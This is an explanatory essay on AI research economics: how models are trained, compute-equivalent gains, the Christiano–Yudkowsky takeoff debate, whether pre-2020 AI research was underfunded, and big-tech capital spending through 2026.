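# AI investment since 2022 and whether easy research gains remain

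## What counts as an easy gain in AI research?

An easy gain in AI research is a large improvement in AI that takes few resources to find relative to its value. Whether many such gains remain became a pressing question after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and spending on AI began to rise steeply. Much of the money goes to frontier labs, which train some of the most capable AI models in the world, and they spend much of it on compute, the calculation used to train, test and run AI systems. Some observers think that so much effort must already have found the easy gains, while others think that most of it went into bigger machines. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how developers make a model and what "easy" could mean.

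### How a language model is made

Chatbots run on language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that take in text and predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. Developers train a model by running a great deal of text through it and adjusting the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. They do this on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and measure the computation in GPU-hours or arithmetic operations.

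The search for easy gains starts with ablations, experiments in which developers train small models, change one ingredient at a time and compare the scores. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, is an unusually frank account of this work. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the standard ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight GPUs about a day and a half. The team ran more than 100 ablations, which together with debugging and a restart used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Labs run these experiments because intuition is a poor guide. Scientific papers, for example, can make a small model worse, even though they seem like ideal training material.

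The final training run comes next and produces the model a company releases. Frontier labs publish little about theirs, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the run was pretraining, the long pass through general text. For the version with 32 billion parameters, pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 44 days, first on 512 GPUs and then on 1,024. The model then trained for a day and a half on material rich in mathematics and code, and for about a day on long documents so that it could handle long inputs. More compute in pretraining lets a lab use a larger model, more text, or both.

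Later training turns this text predictor into something people can use. Developers show the model good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then give it problems with checkable solutions and reinforce the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). For Olmo 3 this took about nine days, partly because the team had to repeat stages with different settings to see which worked. The whole process, from the start of training to the last evaluation, took 56 days and cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. That sum excludes the research used to develop the recipe, which the team did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. According to *RL environments and RL for science*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its flagship models for 18 months on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, and got its gains in that time from later training alone.

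Running a model also takes compute for as long as it is in service, and it takes more when the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. According to figures that the research group Epoch AI derived from press reports, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for answering users.

Research compute includes all the compute spending that goes into developing models, from experiments and data generation to final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to final runs, including later training. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

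### Three sources of improvement

A new model can beat an old one because its developers used more compute, better methods or better data. The first route, scaling, means using more compute, data and parameters with broadly the same method. Better methods, or algorithmic progress, reduce the compute needed for the same performance. The standard example is the Transformer, a 2017 network design that displaced the older LSTM and still underlies today's language models. With better data, a model learns more from each token. In 2019 a typical training set held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted; by 2025 developers were filtering scrapes of the whole web with classifiers trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

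Forecasters have often split progress into compute and "algorithms" and counted better data as part of algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that much of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by pairing model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and training small models on the combinations. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The models were very small and the tests fairly easy, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have spare capacity. They add that better recipes may have helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which a measure of efficiency does not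 capture.

The sources of a gain also can't always be separated cleanly. Reinforcement learning on language models needed new methods, but as Millidge points out, it also needed models that already solved some of the problems, because there is nothing to reinforce if a model never succeeds. Those models were competent largely because of their training data.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Test scores have no common unit, so five more points on a mathematics test may be a greater improvement than five more on a quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts improvements into compute. It compares two models trained with the same amount of compute C, one by the old method and one by the new. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute the old method would have needed to reach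 the new method's higher score.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines a method's gain by how much compute it saves. A method has a gain of f if it needs only C/f compute to match what the old method does with C, so a method with a gain of 4 reaches the same score with a quarter of the compute. A lab that had budgeted $100 million of compute for a run could train the model it planned for $25 million, or spend the full $100 million on a model that would otherwise have cost $400 million.

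Researchers have estimated such a gain for Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On several tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the extra training improved results on those tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original. Twenty is a lower bound because GPT-3 still did worse. The gain is also limited to certain tasks, since a calculator helps with sums but not with essays, whereas more pretraining tends to help with most things.

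Gains from separate changes do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of changes whose individual gains multiply to 21.7, but they measured a total gain of 7.9. A gain can also depend on scale, so a compute-equivalent gain is incomplete without the scale at which it was measured. In their experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one.

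### Cost, size and foresight

Whether a gain counts as easy depends on how much it helps, how many resources it takes to find, and whether anyone could have seen it in advance.

Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested had gains below 2x. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a similar pattern from inside a lab: frequent gains of about 1.2x, some of about 2x, and occasionally one of about 10x (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026). A 10x gain is plainly large, but a 1.2x gain, though worth having if it takes no effort, is not what people hope for when they ask whether easy gains remain.

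Cost is harder to pin down, because having an idea is often the cheapest part. Suppose a lab plans a final training run for $100 million. One of its researchers thinks of a change to the model's design and tries it on a tiny model, all for $10,000. The trial shows a gain of 1.1, which could be chance, so the lab trains three larger test models for $1 million, $3 million and $10 million. The largest shows a gain of 2, which cuts the cost of the planned run to $50 million. The lab has then spent $14 million on testing to save $50 million. But if only one such idea in five survives, and the other four fail only at the last test, the lab spends $70 million on testing to save $50 million. Suppose also that the new design makes every answer 20% more expensive to produce, and that the lab spends $400 million a year on answering users. That adds $80 million a year, more than the whole saving on training.

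Chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to work through a problem step by step, is an example of the last difficulty. Davidson and colleagues put its gain above 9 on many tests. It needs no extra training, but it makes each answer about ten times as expensive to run. That extra cost is well worth it for someone with a few hard questions, but may not be for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

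An easy gain should be one that looked easy in advance, because almost any good idea looks easy in hindsight. In 2020, an influential set of formulas gave developers a way to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more text. The formulas recommended too little text, and this was corrected only in 2022, by changing the ratio. The correction was easy to state and apply, but it may not have been easy to find. Byrnes suggests that the error made little difference until training runs had become very large, and that exposing it took a series of expensive runs.

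Researchers usually use small trials to predict whether an idea will work at scale, but it is unclear how far to trust them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Hugging Face's rule is that a change that hurts a small model can safely be dropped, while one that helps needs longer trials. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this rule would discard any method that hurts at small scale but helps at large scale, and that such methods might exist. They did not find one. If any do exist, a field that screens its ideas on small models could miss them for years, however much it spent.

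### Two readings of the investment boom

One view is that the boom has used up the easy gains. Thousands of capable people with strong financial motives have been looking for improvements, and they would have found the cheap ideas with large benefits first. The remaining gains should be small, expensive or both. Epoch AI expresses this intuition when it considers whether big gains might still be possible without more training compute, asking "otherwise, why haven't we found these innovations already?" The idea predates the boom, and a version of it runs through a long debate between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

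The other reading depends on what the money buys. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing disclosed $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, which pay for computing capacity rather than a search for ideas. If most spending goes on running known methods at larger scale, the total is a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone has explored the alternatives. Conceptual gains, which come from a new idea about how AI should learn or be built, may then still be easy to find because few people have looked for them.

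The size of individual gains affects whether AI advances in small steps or in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, a method with a gain of 4 is equivalent to about one year of compute growth, and a method with a gain of 1,000 to nearly five. Many small gains from many labs add up to a fairly smooth curve, which competitors and governments can extend to predict roughly what is coming. A single very large gain would be a discontinuity, equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate, and it might not require a large lab. Davidson and colleagues point out that far more people can afford to enhance an existing model than to train one, and they suggest that developers put safeguards in place before a model reaches the level known to be dangerous.

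The two readings do not correspond exactly to steps and jumps. Byrnes expects a sudden leap, even though he thinks researchers quickly get close to the limit of any given approach, which would seem to favor small steps. He reasons that if someone finds a different approach, work on it should reach its limit quickly too.

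## Why might heavy spending use up easy gains?

Paul Christiano explained why spending should use up easy gains while arguing about how suddenly AI will transform the world. In a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds", he predicted a fairly gradual change, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the successor to Robin Hanson, an economist who defended gradual progress against Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. Yudkowsky still expected a far more abrupt change when he and Christiano debated the essay in a long online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), over a year before ChatGPT. Most of the reasoning about money comes from that chat.

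### From neglected problems to small steps

Christiano starts from the claim that something is easier to improve when less money has been spent on it. The first serious team to work on a neglected problem can fix obvious mistakes and bring in tools that already work elsewhere, but later teams can't repeat those improvements.

He separately predicts that valuable technologies will attract a great deal of money, for a reason given in the 2018 essay. Suppose a company can raise some sum today to train an enormously powerful system. Six months ago, someone could have raised half as much to train a weaker one and made very large profits from it for six months. Investors who foresee this will fund the weaker system rather than wait for the more powerful one.

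Once a field attracts heavy spending, its leading projects make the easy improvements first. Yudkowsky had described an AI system that fails until its developers learn the right trick, such as batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range during training. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he did not expect it at the state of the art, because the projects there "have picked the low hanging fruit". A team that is behind can improve quickly by copying the leading projects, which have nobody ahead of them to copy.

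The remaining gains should come in small steps. A week later, in a further discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, Christiano said this was already happening. He said new methods were increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size, and big surprises were getting rarer. He also gave a statistical reason. When many people each contribute small changes, luck averages out and the total becomes easier to predict.

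Progress can still be fast, since a field can take many small steps in a year, and Christiano expected AI to improve quickly. He also thought the supply of easy gains could grow. Larger models run into problems that smaller ones don't have, and solving those problems yields gains that were worth little before. He expected a crowded field to find these new gains soon after they appeared.

Christiano is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost. But a tenfold return doesn't surprise him if someone picked the case because it had worked, since the many failures also cost money.

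### Why the pace of spending matters

In the 2021 chat, Christiano put AI research at about $10 billion a year and research on computer hardware at about $100 billion. These were rough guesses, and ten minutes earlier he had suggested "perhaps $1B/year" for the relevant technologies. He expected investment to reach the trillions before AI transforms the economy, largely in the hope of future profit. A newcomer would then have to compete with an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research. Yudkowsky asked whether hundreds of billions would already have the same effect, and Christiano agreed that pulling ahead would be hard at that level, though still possible.

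Christiano counted hardware research and new computing clusters in the trillions, as well as the search for better methods. This makes the total less relevant to the claim about easy gains, because a new data centre doesn't test any ideas until somebody uses it for experiments. Comparisons with actual spending, such as Anthropic's future leases, have the same problem.

Christiano also said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in its whole history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

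He gave no formula, but we can see why the pace matters by assuming that each doubling of a field's total research spending to date improves its methods by the same factor. If that total grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every three years. Going from $100 billion to $1.1 trillion takes about three and a half doublings, so a field that did it in one year would make as much progress as it would in almost eleven years at 25% growth. In a field that had already spent $10 trillion, the same extra trillion would add only about a seventh of a doubling. The first field advances more because it still has many cheap improvements left, and researchers find them all at once.

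A sudden jump in spending would probably achieve less than this, because a budget can grow tenfold much faster than the number of people who know how to spend it well. Christiano imagined investment so heavy that the supply of skilled workers became the main limit. But his argument predicts small steps only for a field that has had time to put its money to use. It allows for unusually fast progress while spending is still accelerating. In the follow-up, he gave the example of a problem that goes from a few individuals working on it to Google spending $10 billion on it within a few years.

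Christiano and Yudkowsky both treated the amount spent as evidence about who was right. Christiano guessed that building transformative AI, including chips and data centers, would cost around $10 trillion in total, and he thought that the lower the true cost, the more likely a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky said an outside observer should start to lean slightly toward Christiano's view once spending on particular projects passed $50 billion. He thought the evidence might favor Christiano by a factor of about 20 if spending reached $10 trillion.

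### The case of Go

The two disagreed most concretely about Go, a board game that computers had been unable to master for decades. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Forecasters had given it about a 20% chance, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed.

Christiano attributes the result to who was working on the problem. Before DeepMind worked on Go, individual programmers set the state of the art, and one person did most of the work on Zen, an earlier Go program. When a large lab takes over from an individual, it can make years of progress quickly. Christiano does not think it takes trillions of dollars to rule out another such jump.

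In the first conversation, Christiano put the jump at "a few years". He then tried to work it out from Elo ratings, which measure a player's strength by results against other players. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points stronger than the systems of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the old rate. DeepMind had needed about five years, so AlphaZero was some 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for the more powerful hardware it used during play, and noted that games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top. He finally estimated that AlphaZero was probably ten years ahead, which he admitted was "just a lot bigger than 5".

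Christiano expects jumps in areas that have received little money, so AlphaGo's ten-year jump is consistent with his view. It also shows how much progress a well-funded team of modest size can make on a problem that few people have worked on. By Yudkowsky's count, the team had about 15 people, and it used Google's specialised chips.

Yudkowsky distrusted the whole calculation. He argued that someone looking back can usually find a scale on which events look orderly, and said he did not remember AI researchers announcing a year in advance that Go programs were about to overtake the professionals. Christiano replied that his trend came from a graph drawn in 2014, before AlphaGo. That answers the charge that he chose the scale afterwards, but it does not show that anyone used the graph to predict AlphaGo.

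### AlphaFold 2 and the Transformer

Yudkowsky also cited AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind system, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He said that it shocked specialists even though the first AlphaFold had already surprised them. He thought its parts had precedents scattered around the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to put them together. Christiano said that he did not know what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people had been working on the problem, and guessed that its value was small. This is his weakest reply, because his argument depends on how crowded the problem was.

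His argument was stronger for the Transformer. He thought that the older LSTM, with the same kind of later refinements, would need only about three times as much compute to match it. Yudkowsky doubted this, and Gundlach and colleagues later measured larger gains. But even their 29-fold figure equals only about two and a half years of growth in training compute. That makes the Transformer a very good idea, but a much smaller jump than the one in Go. Neither man thought he could have identified it in advance, so it was hardly an easy gain.

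Yudkowsky also denies that small technical steps have to produce small steps in ability. He points out that AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go. His main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have almost all of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. In the 2018 essay, Christiano had answered that evolution was not selecting for that kind of usefulness, so it could rise sharply as a side effect, whereas AI developers aim for usefulness directly and will pay for partial success. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves such leaps are possible, whatever the designer is aiming at.

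That seems right, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often to expect such jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considered the arguments for a large discontinuity in AI and found none that justified putting its probability above the extremely low base rate for all technologies, though it called the question open. Christiano has a similar impression of history. He saw long, laborious progress in translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, and jumps mostly in areas where few people were working.

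### Where does a field end?

If jumps happen in uncrowded fields, how one defines a field matters a great deal. Few people worked on Go programs before DeepMind did, but software as a whole had many people and a lot of money. In the first conversation, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that someone might respond to AlphaGo by asking, "But weren't other companies investing billions in Better Software?"

The objection is serious because a theory predicts nothing if its defenders can redraw the boundary after the event to fit any result. Suppose that a small group finds a new way for machines to learn and overtakes every frontier lab. A defender of Christiano could say that AI was crowded but this method was not, so the theory had been right all along.

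Christiano replies that we should count the money spent on the problem itself. He said investment in better software never implied that Go programs would be hard to improve, because almost none of it went into playing Go. For advanced AI, his argument depends on how much people are spending to get machines to do whatever would make them so powerful. If many companies are already paying for that ability, Yudkowsky would have to say that hardly anyone is working on the problem, not just that the companies are looking in slightly the wrong place.

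This makes the argument testable if someone names the problem and counts the money beforehand. The test isn't quite decisive, because people can describe the same work broadly or narrowly. "Making language models more useful" is now a very crowded problem. "Finding a way for machines to learn from far less data" may be a much less crowded one, even though solving it would also make language models more useful. Under Christiano's rule, both count as work on the broader problem, because that is what customers pay for. This is reasonable if the money spent on a goal is spread across different approaches, but much less so if nearly all of it goes to one.

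### Neglected corners of a rich field

Yudkowsky thinks investors usually neglect some approaches. He says major advances often come "in places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a small part of all the work on machines for travel, and the first nuclear reactor was a small part of military research. Christiano's view requires that nobody can spend $1 billion on the decisive approach to AI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky doubts that investors are so thorough, arguing that if they acted on every foreseeable profit, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready when Covid-19 appeared.

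Christiano replies that new approaches usually start out bad. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and as it improved, more people joined in and flying became an industry. A new approach to AI could improve faster than the old one and overtake it, but he expects competitors to be using the new approach already while it is still slightly worse. He adds that when a few people do make a large jump, the result usually isn't very important, which is also why so few were working on it.

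The atomic bomb is the hardest case for him, and he accepts that it was more sudden than almost any other technology. He notes that it still took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. But he also estimates that the project received only a couple of percent of munitions spending. The most important new weapon got a small share of the money even though the field was well funded, much as Yudkowsky would expect.

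In his reply, Christiano also assumes that investors can recognise a promising approach while it still performs poorly. They would struggle to recognise a method that hurts small models and helps only very large ones, if any such method exists.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet that would settle their disagreement, with little success at the time. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable quantity. Yudkowsky said that in 2015 he could not have named Go as the trend that would break, and that he would have had to bet on a whole collection of trends. Christiano said that a big break in the relationship between a model's size and its performance would count against him, as would changes in method that improve a model as much as making it ten times larger, on tasks of real economic value. He allowed for perhaps one such change in each important task.

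## Was AI research underfunded before 2020?

AI research before 2020 was underfunded if people at the time could have expected an extra dollar of research to return well over a dollar, either to the investor or to society. If gains come most easily where little money has gone, AI should have had plenty of them before the boom. Some results from those years do look remarkably cheap today, but that alone does not show underfunding. An investor who turned down research that would have made a profit missed a good bet. If most of the benefit would have gone to other people, the investor may have been right to refuse, but society still got too little research.

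### Why firms underspend on ideas

A firm that pays for research usually keeps only part of the benefit. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) describes how the rest goes to competitors who copy the idea, customers who get more out of the product than they pay for it, and later researchers who build on the work. Its examples of ideas that others could copy include Henry Ford's assembly line and the AI algorithms of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A firm that weighs only its own share of the benefit against the whole cost will reject some projects that would be well worth the money to society.

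Firms can also spend too much on research. A company with a slightly better product may make large profits by taking customers from its rivals, even though those customers gain little. Several companies may also each pay for the same discovery.

Jones and Summers estimate the net effect of research from the growth of the whole economy. Suppose the United States stopped all research for a year and then resumed the same projects. It would save a year's research spending, about 2.7% of national income. But every later advance would arrive a year late, leaving income about 1.8% lower from then on, because income per person normally grows by that much in a year. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent loss of 1.8% has a present value of 0.018/0.05, or 36% of a year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives 13.3, so a dollar of research returns $13.30 on average. This accounts for failed projects, because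 total spending includes their cost.

The $13.30 figure is based on the assumption that research produces all growth in income per person. But new ideas often need new equipment before anyone benefits, and they can take years to reach the market. Jones and Summers regard about $5 in benefits per dollar spent as a conservative average.

Whether research is underfunded depends on the return to the next dollar, though, which may be lower than the average return if researchers crowd into the same problems. In the cases Jones and Summers work through, the next dollar returns between $3.70 and $11.40. The lowest figure assumes that doubling research effort raises its output by only 17%. These cases all start from the $13.30 average rather than the cautious estimate of $5, so the returns are probably somewhat high.

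By this standard, society underfunds almost all research, including AI research. Showing that AI was a special case would require evidence that its results were unusually valuable for their cost. National income is also an incomplete measure, since it would miss many of the harms that people fear from getting powerful AI sooner.

### Three cheap results

AlexNet, an image-recognition network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto, won a major contest in 2012. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the researchers wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the memory on the cards and how long they were willing to train it. They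 expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

The Transformer was about as cheap to train. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues trained the larger of their two main models for three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017). It slightly outscored a combination of older models at English-to-French translation, using about one-fiftieth of the computation to train. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that this run cost $289 to $981 on rented hardware (*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, 2019). By the same method, they estimated that GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, cost $12,902 to $43,008.

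GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was far more expensive. The cloud company Lambda estimated that training it cost over $4.6 million, as Meyer (2024) reports in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the hardware cost about $4 million over the model's whole development, counting only the value the chips lost while the project used them. Less favorable assumptions about hardware prices and trial runs put the total in the tens of millions. Even that is small compared with the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

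The price of a single training run leaves out the experiments that led to it. Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of one of their own projects, a program for analyzing sentences. Training the model once cost $52 to $175, but over six months they had started 4,789 training jobs, at a total cost of $103,000 to $350,000. The whole project used 2,000 times as much computing time as a single run. The Transformer's eight developers also tested "countless model variants", by their own account. Including their salaries, developing the Transformer therefore probably cost millions of dollars.

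### What was the Transformer worth?

It would be very hard to put a price on everything the Transformer made possible. A narrower measure is the money it later saved on compute, and GPT-4 alone is enough for a rough calculation.

If the Transformer team used 2,000 times the compute of its larger published run, as Strubell and colleagues did in their project, the compute for the discovery would have cost about $2 million at the top rental price of $981 per run. If all eight authors also worked on it full time for a year, their labor would add $2.6 million. That assumes $330,000 each, Cottier and colleagues' median estimate of what an AI researcher costs an employer, including shares. The total, rounded up, is $5 million.

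Cottier and colleagues estimate the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at $90 million. Christiano's low guess is that an LSTM would have needed three times as much compute, which would have raised the hardware cost to $270 million. On that guess, the Transformer saved $180 million. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, five years after the Transformer was discovered. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the saving was worth about $112 million in 2017, or 22 times the cost of the research.

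This assumes that OpenAI would have paid the higher bill, which seems plausible because it spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022, according to leaks cited in *Report on frontier model training*. If it had trained a smaller model instead, the Transformer would have been worth less than $180 million to it.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have found an equally good design by 2022, which is much more doubtful. If another team had found one in 2021, the 2017 discovery would get credit only for savings on models built before then. For GPT-3, with its $4 million of hardware, the same method gives a saving of $8 million, worth $6 million in 2017, which is barely more than the research cost. Other models from those years would raise the total, as would any benefit to users, so the Transformer was very probably a bargain. How good a bargain it was depends largely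 on how long it would have taken someone else to find a substitute.

Google paid for this research, while its competitor OpenAI got the saving on GPT-4. Google also benefited from the Transformer, but even a firm that had foreseen all this would have had less reason than society to fund the work.

### What the labs had to spend

OpenAI started small, spending $11.2 million in 2016, according to tax data published by Civic Intelligence. When it applied for tax exemption as a nonprofit that year, its assets included a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, now its chief executive, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. By 2018 its revenue had reached $50 million, and Civic Intelligence lists $36.1 million of expenses other than salaries and similar items.

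At least one lab had plenty of money for AI research before the boom. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year by 2018, according to its accounts, and Google's parent company could easily afford those losses. But DeepMind was best known for systems that play games, so its budget is weak evidence of how much anyone was spending on language models.

Training budgets were already rising quickly from a very low base. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* covers 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022 and finds that the cost of a final training run grew about threefold each year. Cottier and colleagues looked only at models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, doubling about every nine months.

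In 2020, researchers published formulas for how language models improve with scale, and GPT-3 showed what a much larger model could do. The hardware cost of a model's whole development then rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, and the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284. OpenAI raised $1 billion in 2019 and $10 billion in 2023. Investors evidently had the money and could move it within a few years once they saw a reason to. This suggests they had held back mainly because they lacked evidence or had not paid attention to it.

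Raising budgets this far required much larger backers. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, although the final training run cost only about $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy. The purchase price is about 70 times OpenAI's total spending in 2016.

### How much of this is hindsight?

People remember AlexNet and the Transformer because they worked, so their returns may overstate the typical return on AI research. Jones and Summers raise the same problem with case studies of innovation in general. A study of hybrid corn found a return of $7 for every dollar of research, but few economists have studied crop research that failed. The Transformer's estimated return of 22 to 1 would cover its own cost and that of 21 failed projects of the same size. If there were 50 such failures for every success, this kind of research would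 have lost money, at least counting only the savings on GPT-4.

Strubell and colleagues describe a project with a much poorer return, a 2019 automated search for a better version of the Transformer. It raised the best score for English-to-German translation by 0.1 points, whereas the original Transformer had raised it by more than 2. The search cost about $150,000 at ordinary rental prices for Google's AI chips, and would have cost up to $3.2 million on GPUs. An investor in 2017 would have had trouble telling the two kinds of project apart.

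Computation was also more expensive. Cottier and colleagues assume that a dollar buys about 38% more computation each year. At that rate, the hardware for GPT-3 would have cost around $10 million in 2017 and over $50 million in 2012. The 2012 figure is probably too low because it leaves out the savings from chips that do less precise arithmetic.

Money alone would not have been enough in 2012. Until shortly before then, most collections of labeled images held only tens of thousands of pictures. AlexNet depended on ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million images that other researchers had assembled by hiring people online to label them. The price of AlexNet's two graphics cards does not include the cost of that work. Krizhevsky and colleagues also had to write their own fast GPU code and split the network across both cards, because neither had enough memory to hold it. A lab that spent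 $50 million on a giant language model at the time would have had to build it without the Transformer and with much less experience in choosing text from the web.

Above all, nobody knew how far scaling would work. The AlexNet team correctly expected larger networks to do better at recognizing images. It took a further leap to expect that a large enough program trained to predict text would learn to translate, answer questions and write code. Improvements might have stopped at any point.

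### What people could have known

In hindsight, AI research before 2020 was clearly underfunded. Anyone who could go back to 2017 with today's knowledge would put far more money into Transformers and large training runs, and both the investor and society would probably profit, leaving aside any harm from faster progress.

Judging investors by what they knew at the time requires a different calculation. In 2018, for example, an investor could reasonably have seen either a 5% or a 1% chance that a very large language model would be worth $200 million. At 5%, the expected value is $10 million, enough to justify a $4 million experiment even though it would most likely fail. At 1%, the expected value is only $2 million, so the same experiment is a bad bet.

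But they didn't have to risk the whole sum at once. A run on the scale of GPT-2 cost at most about $43,000 on rented hardware. A lab could have trained a series of models, each several times as expensive as the last, and stopped when the results no longer improved. Most of the money would then have gone to runs that looked promising based on earlier results. Even a sceptic might have paid for the first few runs, since they were cheap and could have revealed something very valuable.

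Jones and Summers offer a more general reason to fund research whose results nobody can predict. They cite a study of a leading venture capital firm, where the partners' first scores for new companies barely predicted which ones would succeed. If investors can't rank projects in advance, the projects they turn down should be about as good as the ones they choose. Extra money would then earn roughly the same return as the money already spent. This argument applies to AI research before 2020 only if there were enough capable people with untested ideas.

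Some evidence from the time suggests that it was. In 2019, before GPT-3, Strubell and colleagues warned that academics with good ideas but no access to large-scale compute could not carry them out, and they proposed a shared, government-funded computing centre. The sums were modest, with an eight-GPU server costing about $20,000 and all the hardware for their own six-month project costing $145,000. As academics, they stood to gain from such a centre. They were also worried about the cost and energy use of large models and wanted researchers to put more effort into efficiency, so they were not simply calling for bigger training runs.

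Given what was known at the time, the case that AI research was underfunded is strongest for experiments costing from thousands of dollars to a few million, especially between the Transformer in 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020. It is much weaker for very large training runs in the early 2010s, when the chips, data and methods were all worse. The case is also stronger from society's point of view than from that of the firms involved, because a company that paid for the experiments and published the results would have shared much of the benefit with its competitors.

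## How much money has gone into AI since 2022?

The experiments that looked like bargains before 2020 cost a few million dollars at most. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) together spent about $95 million an hour on long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips in them (capital expenditure). Frontier labs have also raised and promised very large sums. These sums overlap with the big technology companies' spending, because the labs use much of their money to rent data centres that those companies build.

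### Spending by four technology companies

The table gives each company's total capital expenditure by calendar year, in billions of dollars. The totals include spending unrelated to AI.

| Period | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 28 | 32 | 156 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 41 | 28 | 155 |
| 2024 | 84 | 53 | 76 | 39 | 251 |
| 2025 | 135 | 92 | 118 | 72 | 416 |
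| 2026, third quarter only | 79 | 51 | 45 | 35 | 210 |
| 2026, full-year forecasts | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

Most of the figures up to 2025 come from the blogger Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* (Platformonomics) or are calculated from the growth rates it gives. Amazon's 2023 figure is the four-company total in Platformonomics' second-quarter scoreboard, *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), minus the other three companies' figures. The 2022 figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta come from their annual results. The 2026 rows come from Fitzgerald's third-quarter scoreboard (2026), also called *Follow the CAPEX*. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

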